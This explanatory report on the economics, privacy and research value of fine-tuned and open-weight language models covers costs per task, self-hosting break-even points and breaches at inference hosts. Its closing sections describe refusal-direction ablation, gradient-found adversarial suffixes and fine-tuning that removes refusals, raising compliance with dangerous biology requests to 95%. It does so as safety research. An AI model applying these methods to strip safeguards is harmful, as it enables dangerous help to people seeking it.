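The scores below are from *Composer 2 Technical Report*. CursorBench consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers, and the other two tests are public.

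| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figures | Not available | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, run by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

On Cursor's own test, training raised the model's score by 25 points, close to that of OpenAI's best model at the time. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain was 8.6 points over Kimi's score as measured by Cursor, but only 0.7 over its score as measured by Moonshot. Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same tools and instructions it used for testing, while Kimi had not been trained with them. Part of the measured improvement therefore reflects a better fit to Cursor's product. This is useful to Cursor, but someone who wanted a general coding model would have gained less.

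All the Composer 2 scores are Cursor's own, and outsiders can't repeat CursorBench because it is internal. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, used the same Kimi base with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and that Artificial Analysis independently ranked it third on its index of coding agents.

Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that its base model was Moonshot's Kimi. A developer noticed the base model's name in data that Cursor's service returned, and a Cursor co-founder then acknowledged the omission. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor was using the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

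The open base model let Cursor compete with the frontier labs before it could train a comparable model from scratch. When Composer 2.5 launched, Cursor was already working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model of their own. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the first result of their joint training in July. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August and has since renamed the tool Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

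### Bridgewater's document filter

Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, wanted a model to decide which documents deserve an analyst's attention. It used a smaller model than Cursor did, and its data came from its investors' judgement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how the project kept down the cost of expert labels. Non-experts labelled the documents first. The team trained a model on those labels and had it label the same documents again. Where the two labels differed, either the case was hard or the original label was wrong, so the team sent only those documents to the experts. The team then trained Qwen3-235B on Tinker, starting with GRPO, and tested it on documents not used in training.

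Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* reports that the tuned model averaged 84.7% across six filtering tasks, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, the best frontier model. The tuned model made 30% fewer errors. ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment* adds that it was 13.8 times cheaper to run than the frontier models.

Better prompts alone produced much of the improvement. According to The Rundown AI, frontier models averaged about 50% at first and reached the mid-70s when expert investors wrote the prompts. But the investors wanted at least 80% before relying on a system every day, and only the tuned model reached that.

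The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that these results come from the two companies' own evaluation. The test answers reflect the judgement of Bridgewater's investors, so the model may be good at predicting what Bridgewater would find important without being better at finance in general. The comparison also predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may have narrowed the gap.

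### When fine-tuning does not pay

Companies have little reason to publish failed fine-tuning projects, so the published cases are probably better than average. Even so, the Bridgewater figures suggest when a company should use prompting alone. If Bridgewater's investors had been satisfied with 75% accuracy, lower running costs would have been the only reason to fine-tune.

The training run may be a small part of the cost of fine-tuning. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) describes a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model by itself. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and fixed its own mistakes in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. Fine-tuning lowered the Qwen model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. This is the vendor's own example, and a lower prediction error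 doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to a business.

A newer base model can also make a fine-tune obsolete. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 13 for its predecessor, Inkling-Small. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on investment analysis, the new model needed 75 training steps to reach the level its predecessor reached after 200, and it finished higher. A company that had tuned Inkling-Small would have good reason to start again with the new model. It could reuse its examples, reward code and tests, but not the adapter, because A and B contain corrections to one set of weights.

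## When an open-weight model costs less

Bridgewater's tuned model cost much less to run than the frontier models it beat, and hosts give low cost as a main reason to choose open weights. But "cost" can mean three things, and a model can be cheaper on one and more expensive on another. The price per token is what a host or developer charges for text going into and out of a model. The cost per finished task covers all the tokens a model uses, including its reasoning, the context it rereads at every step and any failed attempts. Total cost adds staff and idle machines, which matter mainly to people who self-host.

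### Price per token

Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison notes that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol and that Anthropic charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5. The prices below date from August to November 2026.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 |
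| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | $0.14 | $0.27 |
| Muse Ember, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Willison (2026) thought in August that DeepSeek V4 Flash might be the best value of any model for its ability. Even so, the table shows no clear divide between open and closed models. The table also omits the discount for cached input, which is 90% for K3.1 Pro. This discount can affect an agent's bill more than either listed price.

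### Cost per finished task

PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) argues that you can tell almost nothing about what an agent's task will cost from the token price, because the number of steps and the failure rate matter much more. In July, for example, Kimi K3's output tokens cost $15 per million, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. But on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work such as making spreadsheets and presentations, K3 cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

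K3 averaged 83 model calls per task, compared with 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its output came to about 120,000 tokens, which cost $1.80 at $15 per million. The other $8.77 must have been spent on input, presumably most of it on the growing history that an agent resends with every call. K3 also averaged 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5. It cost more than Opus 4.8 but produced better work.

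K3.1 Pro compares much better. It cost $2.11 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader set of tests. *키미 K3.1 프로* (송, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much. Opus's higher price per token accounts for a factor of two. The rest must come from differences in how many tokens each model used and how much of its input was cached.

The table shows the cost per task on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in the index, so only rows from the same month are comparable. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

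| Month | Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 61 | $0.55 |
| September | GLM-5.3 | Open | 60 | $0.68 |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 61 | $0.95 |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 61 | $1.23 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 55 | $2.11 |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 | About $5.90 |
| November | Muse Ember | Closed | 36 | $0.14 |
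| November | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 36 | $0.41 |
| November | GLM-5.3 Flash | Open | 28 | $0.58 |
| November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 33 | $0.60 |

Open-weight models cost less per task than some closed models of similar ability and more than others. Some open-weight models generate more tokens, which raises their cost. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared four models with the same index score. The open-weight GLM-5.2 used 141 million output tokens to complete the tests, while the three closed models used between 94 and 125 million. In October, K3.1 Pro used 150 million, while the median model used 87 million.

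These are costs per task attempted, but buyers care about the cost per task completed. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $1.60 and succeeds 90% of the time. If the buyer can retry after a failure, each success costs an average of $2 with the first model and $1.78 with the second. If a person also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, those costs rise to $12 and $7.33. A more reliable model can therefore be worth a much higher token price when people have to check the work.

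### Muse Ember, a cheap closed model

Meta released Muse Ember, a model whose weights are not public, on 9 November 2026. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for work that agents repeat all day, such as tool calls and extracting data from documents. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash both cost about four times as much per task and scored lower, so open weights alone do not make a model cheaper.

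Small size probably explains more. Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's larger Muse Wonder, which scored only eight points higher. But size doesn't explain everything either. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same score and the same input and output prices as Ember but costs nearly three times as much per task. Haiku writes about three times as many tokens, and Anthropic charges two and a half times as much for cached input.

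Meta's price also may not reflect what Ember costs to run, since Meta could be selling it cheaply to win customers. If Meta raised the price, customers couldn't switch to another host because no other company can host Ember. The price already triples for prompts above 200,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember*. With an open-weight model, any host can undercut a seller who charges too much, which limits the price but doesn't guarantee that it will be the lowest.

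Ember is also weak on factual knowledge. It declined to answer 64% of the questions on one test and got 21% right, compared with 35% for Haiku. On 8 December, Meta replaced it with Muse Ember 1.1, which scored 41 on the Intelligence Index at $0.08 per task (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

### When renting machines beats paying by the token

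A company that uses enough tokens can save money by running the model on rented machines. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, give the break-even point as

tokens per month = monthly machine cost ÷ hosted price per token

Eight accelerators at $3 an hour each cost $17,280 over a 30-day month. If a host charges $1 per million tokens, the company breaks even at 17.28 billion tokens a month, or about 6,700 a second around the clock. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that in mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an Nvidia H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the break-even point for eight H100s is between 15.8 and 20.3 billion tokens a month.

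The comparison has to use the hosted price of the same model, or of one that does the job equally well. With three input tokens for every output token, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 17 cents per million tokens from a host. Its weights take up 167 GB, so it would fit on four H100s, which together rent for about $7,900 a month. Renting them would break even at about 46 billion tokens a month, or 17,600 a second.

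Kimi K3.1 Pro has as many weights as K3. If it takes up the same space, it would need about sixteen H200s, which cost $36,300 a month at Together AI's lowest rate. Hosted tokens cost $4 per million for the same mix, so self-hosting breaks even at 9 billion tokens a month, a fifth of the volume for V4 Flash. The machines cost more than four times as much as V4 Flash's, but the hosted tokens cost more than twenty times as much. Self-hosting therefore pays off at a lower volume for models with high hosted prices.

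The cost per task gives a simpler and probably better estimate, because it includes the cache discount. Dividing $36,300 by $2.11 gives about 17,200 tasks a month, or 24 an hour, day and night.

The formula gives the number of tokens a company would need to use to break even, but it doesn't account for how many the machines can produce. Olympio and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights on a single Nvidia A100 costing $2,241 a month. If a hosted model costs $0.60 per million tokens, the A100 would break even at 3.7 billion tokens a month. They put its capacity at 288 million a month and conclude that token prices alone can't justify self-hosting on one processor.

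That capacity looks much too low. It works out to about 110 tokens a second, but in the same tests 200 simultaneous users each received more than 20 tokens a second, which implies over 4,000 in total. At that rate, the machine would process its monthly break-even volume in about eleven days. At a hosted price of $0.15, it would need to process 14.9 billion tokens a month to break even, and it probably couldn't do that even at full speed.

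### Idle machines and staff

Few companies keep a machine busy all month. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how underuse affects cost by running Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 at $6.98 an hour, with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens per request.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
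| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The same model on the same chip cost 24 times as much per token when the chip was nearly idle as when it was heavily loaded. The chip's rent was high. At $2.74 an hour, every cost in the table would fall by about 60%, but the ratio wouldn't change. The load that gives the lowest cost isn't practical for a chatbot, because users would wait several seconds for each answer to begin. Patil turned off prefix caching, so a service whose prompts share long beginnings should have a lower cost per token under heavy load than the table shows.

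Hardware takes much longer to pay for itself if it runs only during working hours. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) assumes that sixteen A100s, bought for $240,000, would produce 507 million tokens a month with Kimi K2. That is 800 tokens a second for 176 hours, or about eight hours every working day. Even if the owner saved $15 per million tokens, recovering the purchase price would take over two and a half years, before counting electricity. In the example with eight accelerators, breaking even on 176 hours a month would require processing over 27,000 tokens a second. A company that rents by the hour can switch machines off at night, though it usually pays a higher rate for that flexibility.

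Small firms have the same problem with cheaper hardware. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers, would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to break even at a million tokens a day. At 30 million a day, the same arithmetic gives less than ten months.

Olympio and colleagues mention engineering work but don't estimate its cost. Suppose half of one engineer's time costs $7,500 a month. Adding that to the rent of eight accelerators raises the break-even point by 43%, to about 25 billion tokens. For the single A100, the break-even point rises from 3.7 billion to 16 billion tokens, more than the machine could produce. Staff costs therefore matter most for small deployments, and a company that already employs people to run such machines has an advantage.

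The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, so rents may fall further. That would make self-hosting cheaper, but many hosts rent their machines too. If competition makes them pass on the savings, the hosted price in the formula will also fall, and self-hosting will gain less of an advantage.

### The savings that hosts claim

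Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, said customers find that open models cost six to 60 times less than closed ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026). The lower figure matches Vercel's data for July, when the average open-weight token cost about a sixth as much as the average token from other models. Price lists also show gaps as large as the higher figure. An output token from Claude Opus 5.5 costs 74 times as much as one from DeepSeek V4 Flash, although the two models don't do the same work.

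The independent measurements of cost per task show much smaller savings among models with similar scores. Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much as K3.1 Pro, and Opus 5 cost 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.3. The closed model Muse Spark 1.3 cost less than the open model GLM-5.3.

Together AI's *Together Link* makes the more modest claim that a service connecting open models to a customer's existing coding agent cuts spending on models by over 50%. That saving is plausible for a team that now uses Anthropic's most expensive models for everything, but less likely for one that has already moved its routine work to a cheap closed model.

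### Sending easy tasks to cheap models

A company can use different models for different tasks. With routing, software estimates how hard a request is and picks a model to match. The software can follow a simple rule, such as sending all document labelling to a small model, or use a trained classifier. A cascade instead tries a cheap model on every task, checks the result, and calls a stronger model only if the check fails.

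Suppose the cheap model costs $0.60 per task and the strong one $6, close to the measured costs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Opus 5.5. If the cheap model can handle 80% of tasks, perfect routing costs an average of $1.68 per task. A cascade costs $1.80 because the cheap model also runs on the tasks it fails. At these prices, trying the cheap model first saves money if it succeeds on more than a tenth of tasks, provided checking is free and catches every failure.

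Real savings will usually be smaller, because hard tasks tend to use more tokens. If the hardest 20% of tasks account for half of the strong model's bill, sending the rest to a cheap model can't save more than half, even if the cheap model is free. Checking the cheap model's output can reduce the savings further. Automated tests can reject bad code at almost no cost, but a person may have to read a legal summary to find its mistakes. Switching models partway through a long session also adds cost, because the new model can't use the old model's cache and has to process the whole history again.

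Gillin quotes several software executives who favour this approach. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes a tool for building apps, says that "most agent work isn't hard". Dheeraj Pandey of DevRev reports that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate on typical company tasks in a benchmark DevRev created. These vendors are describing work they know well, and their results may not carry over to harder jobs. K3.1 Pro still trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), so a company with difficult work will probably want a closed model for some of it. The cheap model can also be a closed one, such as Muse Ember.

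## Privacy, permanence and access to the model's insides

Besides lower cost, users and vendors cite privacy, permanence, independence from a few large companies, and research as reasons to choose an open-weight model. Some of these benefits come from the public release of the weights, so even customers who buy tokens from a host get them, but others are available only to people who run the model themselves.

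### Where a prompt travels

Publishing a model's weights does not hide the prompts people send to it. Encryption can protect a prompt as it travels between machines, but the serving engine needs the readable text to generate a response. Privacy therefore depends on who controls the machines that handle the prompt.

When users host a model themselves, their prompts stay on machines they administer, though a cloud company may own the hardware. Prompts sent to a hosting company pass through its systems, which may log them and may run on another company's machines. If users reach the host through a router, their prompts pass through the router company's systems first.

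The host may also forward requests to the model's developer. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Novita, which sells access to MiniMax's open-weight models, confirmed in November 2026 that it had forwarded some requests to MiniMax's own service. Someone who chose Novita to keep confidential text away from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, could have had that text sent there anyway.

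Many hosts offer zero data retention, a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Customers usually can't check whether a host keeps this promise. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), by the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, describes a partial test. From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and working keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. When someone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it had come from.

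Attackers were stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the thieves took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys planted in them within hours, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. At the other two hosts, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention. Deleting text afterwards, even when a host does so as promised, can't prevent this kind of theft, because an attacker on a live server can copy a prompt while the engine is processing it.

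Other leaks involved no break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, where sellers could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. Systems at MiniMax, a Chinese AI laboratory, opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax later said that its security software had extracted and stored links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. It said the requests it checked showed no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders.

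Dragos's method can't detect anyone who copies a prompt without touching the bait, so three breached hosts is a minimum. But an automatic visit to a link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to links after a request, so buying from a big, established company doesn't rule out this behaviour.

*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. Customers can restrict their requests to endpoints that still have the label. They can also exclude hosts that may store data, a stricter setting than excluding hosts that train on it. These settings reduce the number of companies that keep a prompt, but OpenRouter had labelled those 125 endpoints based on the hosts' promises.

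### The incidents at Together AI and Fireworks

Two of the largest independent hosts disclosed leaks in autumn 2026. Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that an incident had affected some of the prompts they sent to its shared service in June and July. The prompts were sent to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly on four days. Together AI had collected them as samples for software testing and kept them in a private store on Hugging Face. The company says the collection was authorised.

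One of Together AI's coding agents then put a credential for that store into a public code repository. Automated scanning caught the mistake and the company reversed it, but an intruder had already used the credential to download the samples. The intruder searched the samples for keys to other services and tried those they found, five of which were Dragos's bait.

Together AI said on 21 November that it had no reason to believe the data had spread further, but it had not yet finished checking whether the samples contained sensitive personal information. It has since made zero retention the default for new accounts, though customers with older accounts still have to turn it on. The setting would have helped in this case because the intruder took stored copies.

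Fireworks had two break-ins in October. On the 6th, an intruder used internal Fireworks credentials to reach keys that a small number of customers had stored in evaluation jobs, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's notices. Fireworks disclosed this on 9 October. Two weeks later, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines by breaking into the cloud company that ran them. They obtained billing records and, from a few customers, keys, parts of datasets and incomplete model weights. Investigators blamed a well-known criminal group motivated by money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

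The stolen datasets and weights matter because hosts increasingly run custom models. According to the company's own figures, reported in Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), more than 95% of the tokens Fireworks serves come from models tuned on customers' data. A customer that fine-tunes at a host gives it training examples as well as daily prompts, and the examples may be more valuable.

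Fireworks said on 9 November that its inference service keeps no data by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. On the same day Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, began telling some customers that attackers had taken their conversations with its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that the company had used Fireworks to classify chats for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The leak affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, and most transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

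Fireworks had promised Notion in their contract not to retain data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion's finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". The two companies' statements are hard to reconcile unless Fireworks counts the transcripts as a stored dataset rather than inference traffic. That distinction would matter little to the people who wrote the chats, many of whom had probably never heard of Fireworks. They learned of the theft 16 days after the second break-in.

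### Self-hosted servers can leak too

With self-hosting, data no longer passes through the host, the router or any resellers. The user also becomes responsible for security, which many users handle badly. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or in an office, accepts requests only from the same computer by default and doesn't require a password. If the owner changes one setting so that colleagues can connect, and no firewall blocks outside access, anyone on the internet can connect as well.

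The security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported in January 2026 that they had found about 175,000 such Ollama servers in 130 countries. They counted every address that appeared over 293 days, so fewer were exposed at any one time. A much smaller search by Cisco in 2025 found just over 1,100, about a fifth of which had a model ready to answer strangers. An open Ollama server lets strangers use the owner's hardware and delete models, but it doesn't keep a list of past prompts, so these counts don't measure how many prompts have leaked.

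The serving software can also have security flaws. In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run commands on a server belonging to the host NEAR AI. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in its "confidential mode", which relies on protected hardware. Hardware attestation doesn't rule out such flaws. A self-hoster running the same version would have had the same flaw, though an attacker would first have had to reach the server.

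Dragos considers self-hosting worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine on its list, Nvidia's DGX Spark, costs $6,950 and has 128 GB of memory. That is enough for gpt-oss-120b but less than a tenth the size of Kimi K3's weights. A company that needs K3's abilities and complete privacy has to buy or rent far more hardware, or send only its less sensitive tasks to a host.

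Privacy comes from running the model on machines the user controls. Open weights are the most common way to do that, but Google also sells its closed Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, including ones without an internet connection. Taiwan's guidelines for government staff forbid entering confidential information into generative AI, with an exception for models on an agency's own premises that does not cover hosted open-weight models. The agency must first confirm that the environment is secure, and whether it may use the model depends on how secret the material is.

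### Keeping a model after its developer moves on

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. Many people had built working habits around the older model, and some had come to rely on it for company. After complaints, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days, and chief executive Sam Altman called the sudden withdrawal a mistake. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people, and none of them could run the model elsewhere.

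Hosts drop open-weight models too, usually because demand has fallen and they could earn more by running something newer on the same processors. Groq, a host that uses its own chips, stopped serving Google's Gemma 2 9B in October 2025 and pointed customers to a Llama model of similar size. Customers who wanted to keep using Gemma could look for another host or download the model. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up about 18 GB, which fits on a single graphics card.

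This benefit comes partly from the weights being open. Even a hosted customer who has never downloaded them is protected against the developer's decisions, as long as another company is willing to run the model. OpenRouter's removal of three hosts is a small example, because other hosts could keep serving the same models. A closed model can also have several sellers, but its developer can end the service at all of them.

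A small company can keep running Gemma 2 on its own machine for years after hosts drop it, but probably can't do the same with K3. For the largest models, continued access depends on whether enough other customers still want the same model.

Customers with custom models should keep their own copies of the adapter, its base model and the training examples, because relying on the host to store them is risky. After its October break-ins, Fireworks temporarily switched off the function that let customers upload and download their own datasets for training and batch jobs. The company had good security reasons, but customers without their own copies could no longer fetch their data that way when they might most have wanted to leave.

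A saved model also needs maintenance. The weights stay the same, but the software around them has to change, at least to fix security holes like the one in SGLang. A later version of an engine may no longer support an old model's design. The model's knowledge also stops at its training date. Permanence is most useful when consistency matters more than new abilities, such as in a medical study that must use the same model for every patient.

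### National projects, neglected languages and offline use

Tse and colleagues argue that open weights spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few countries and companies. They list the benefits in general terms, including better service for languages that large developers neglect. Projects in Switzerland and Singapore pursue this in two quite different ways.

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre trained a model called Apertus from scratch. They released it in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights, with its training data and code. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens from more than a thousand languages, about 40% of them not in English. It covers Romansh, a Swiss national language with only tens of thousands of speakers. In the developers' own tests, the larger Apertus model translated between German and Romansh better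 than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The developers didn't rely on anyone else's weights, but they did rely on a public supercomputer, which most countries don't have.

Singapore's national AI programme built SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, by the cheaper method of training existing open-weight models further on regional text. The fourth generation includes versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. At its release in late 2025, the Qwen version ranked first among open models under 200 billion weights on SEA-HELM, a test of the region's languages. The programme helps run that test, so independent results would be stronger evidence. Singapore can keep every model it has built and can switch suppliers, as it has done, but it still needs a foreign developer to publish the next good base model.

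A small country can also ask a closed developer for help. In 2023, Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, with volunteers rating the model's answers. This gave Iceland access to a stronger model than it could have downloaded at the time, but the work depended on OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI kept the result. No one in Singapore had to ask Alibaba for a partnership, because Alibaba had released its model's weights. A language project has this advantage whether it runs the weights on rented machines or on its own.

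Offline use does require a local copy. In 2025, Meta and the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton announced a version of Llama 3.2 for a computer on the International Space Station, where astronauts could use it to search technical documents without a link to Earth. The same approach suits ships, mines, rural clinics, military units, and security staff who have disconnected a network after an attack. The demonstration in orbit shows that offline use works, but not how much it helps.

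The user's hardware limits offline quality, since a phone or an old laptop can run only small models, which score well below the leading ones. But someone with no connection usually has no other model to use.

### What researchers can do with the weights

A researcher who uses a closed model through a service can send text, read the reply, and sometimes see the probabilities of a few likely tokens. With the weights, the researcher can also record the numbers inside the model as it runs, change them to see the effect, and calculate gradients with respect to both the input text and the weights. Two well-known findings about safety depended on this access.

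In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for the internal cause of refusals in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these lists over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction r in that space. They then removed that direction from each internal list x as the model ran, replacing x with

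x − (x · r) r

where r has length 1 and x · r measures how far x extends along r. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless ones. In each model, then, a behaviour that developers had spent considerable effort on training depended on a single direction. Nobody could have established that by reading replies.

The other finding shows that research on open models can reveal faults in closed ones. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of odd-looking text that would make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They used gradients from Vicuna, a small open-weight model, to estimate which replacement tokens would make a compliant answer more likely, tested the best candidates and repeated the process many times. They then tried the strings on closed models. The attack worked on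 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2, but on only 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Developers of closed models learned of a weakness from this work, as did anyone who wanted to exploit it.

The gap between 66% and 2% is also a reason for caution in applying such results to other models. A mechanism found in a small open model may be absent from a larger closed one, and outsiders can't inspect the closed model to check. This is less of a problem now that open models are about three months behind the frontier than it was when researchers had only Vicuna.

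Researchers don't have to self-host to do this work. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US facility led by Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models and lets researchers send it code that reads or changes the models' internal numbers. Commercial hosts could offer the same but generally sell only text and token probabilities. The developer of a closed model can study it just as thoroughly, or invite outsiders to do so. With open weights, an outsider doesn't need the developer's permission and can publish an unwelcome result without losing access.

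Fixed weights also let other people repeat an experiment. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a coding model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then at Princeton University, pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it and that nobody would be able to check their results. The checks remained possible because OpenAI changed its mind and kept Codex available to researchers through a special programme.

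But researchers who can repeat an experiment on a model can't necessarily repeat its training. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the datasets and training code, not just the weights. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, could locate the direction behind refusals, but they couldn't tell from the weights which training examples had put it there. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model without some of the examples, which only a complete release such as Olmicro allows.

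## Which safeguards survive release

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers put many of the same safeguards on open-weight and closed models, but someone who holds the weights can get around most of them. How much work that takes depends on whether the safeguard is software around the model, a behavior trained into it, or a gap in its knowledge.

| Kind of safeguard | Example | What someone with the weights can do |
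|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | A filter that blocks dangerous requests, or staff who ban abusive accounts | Run the model without it |
| Training to refuse | The model declines to help make a weapon | Train the habit away |
| Missing knowledge | The model never saw the relevant science | Teach it the science, or put documents in the prompt |

A host can still filter and monitor requests, and close accounts, even when a model's weights are public. Some developers also publish filter models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, for others to run alongside a main model. Casper and colleagues think such tools are worth releasing but note that anyone who runs the model can easily disable them. When users host a model themselves, a filter runs only if they install it, and the developer can't see what they ask.

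### How easily refusals disappear

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of removing refusals from Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. After a little further training, or an edit based on the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues had found, the altered models complied with up to 95%.

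The models' knowledge barely changed. The researchers measured it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Accuracy on the biology part rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest, with or without refusals.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by its compliance rate to estimate how much dangerous help it would give. If both of those Llama models complied with 95% of requests, the small one would score 0.52 and the large one 0.81. With refusals intact, nearly all the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tests only the version it is about to publish could therefore miss most of the added danger of a larger model.

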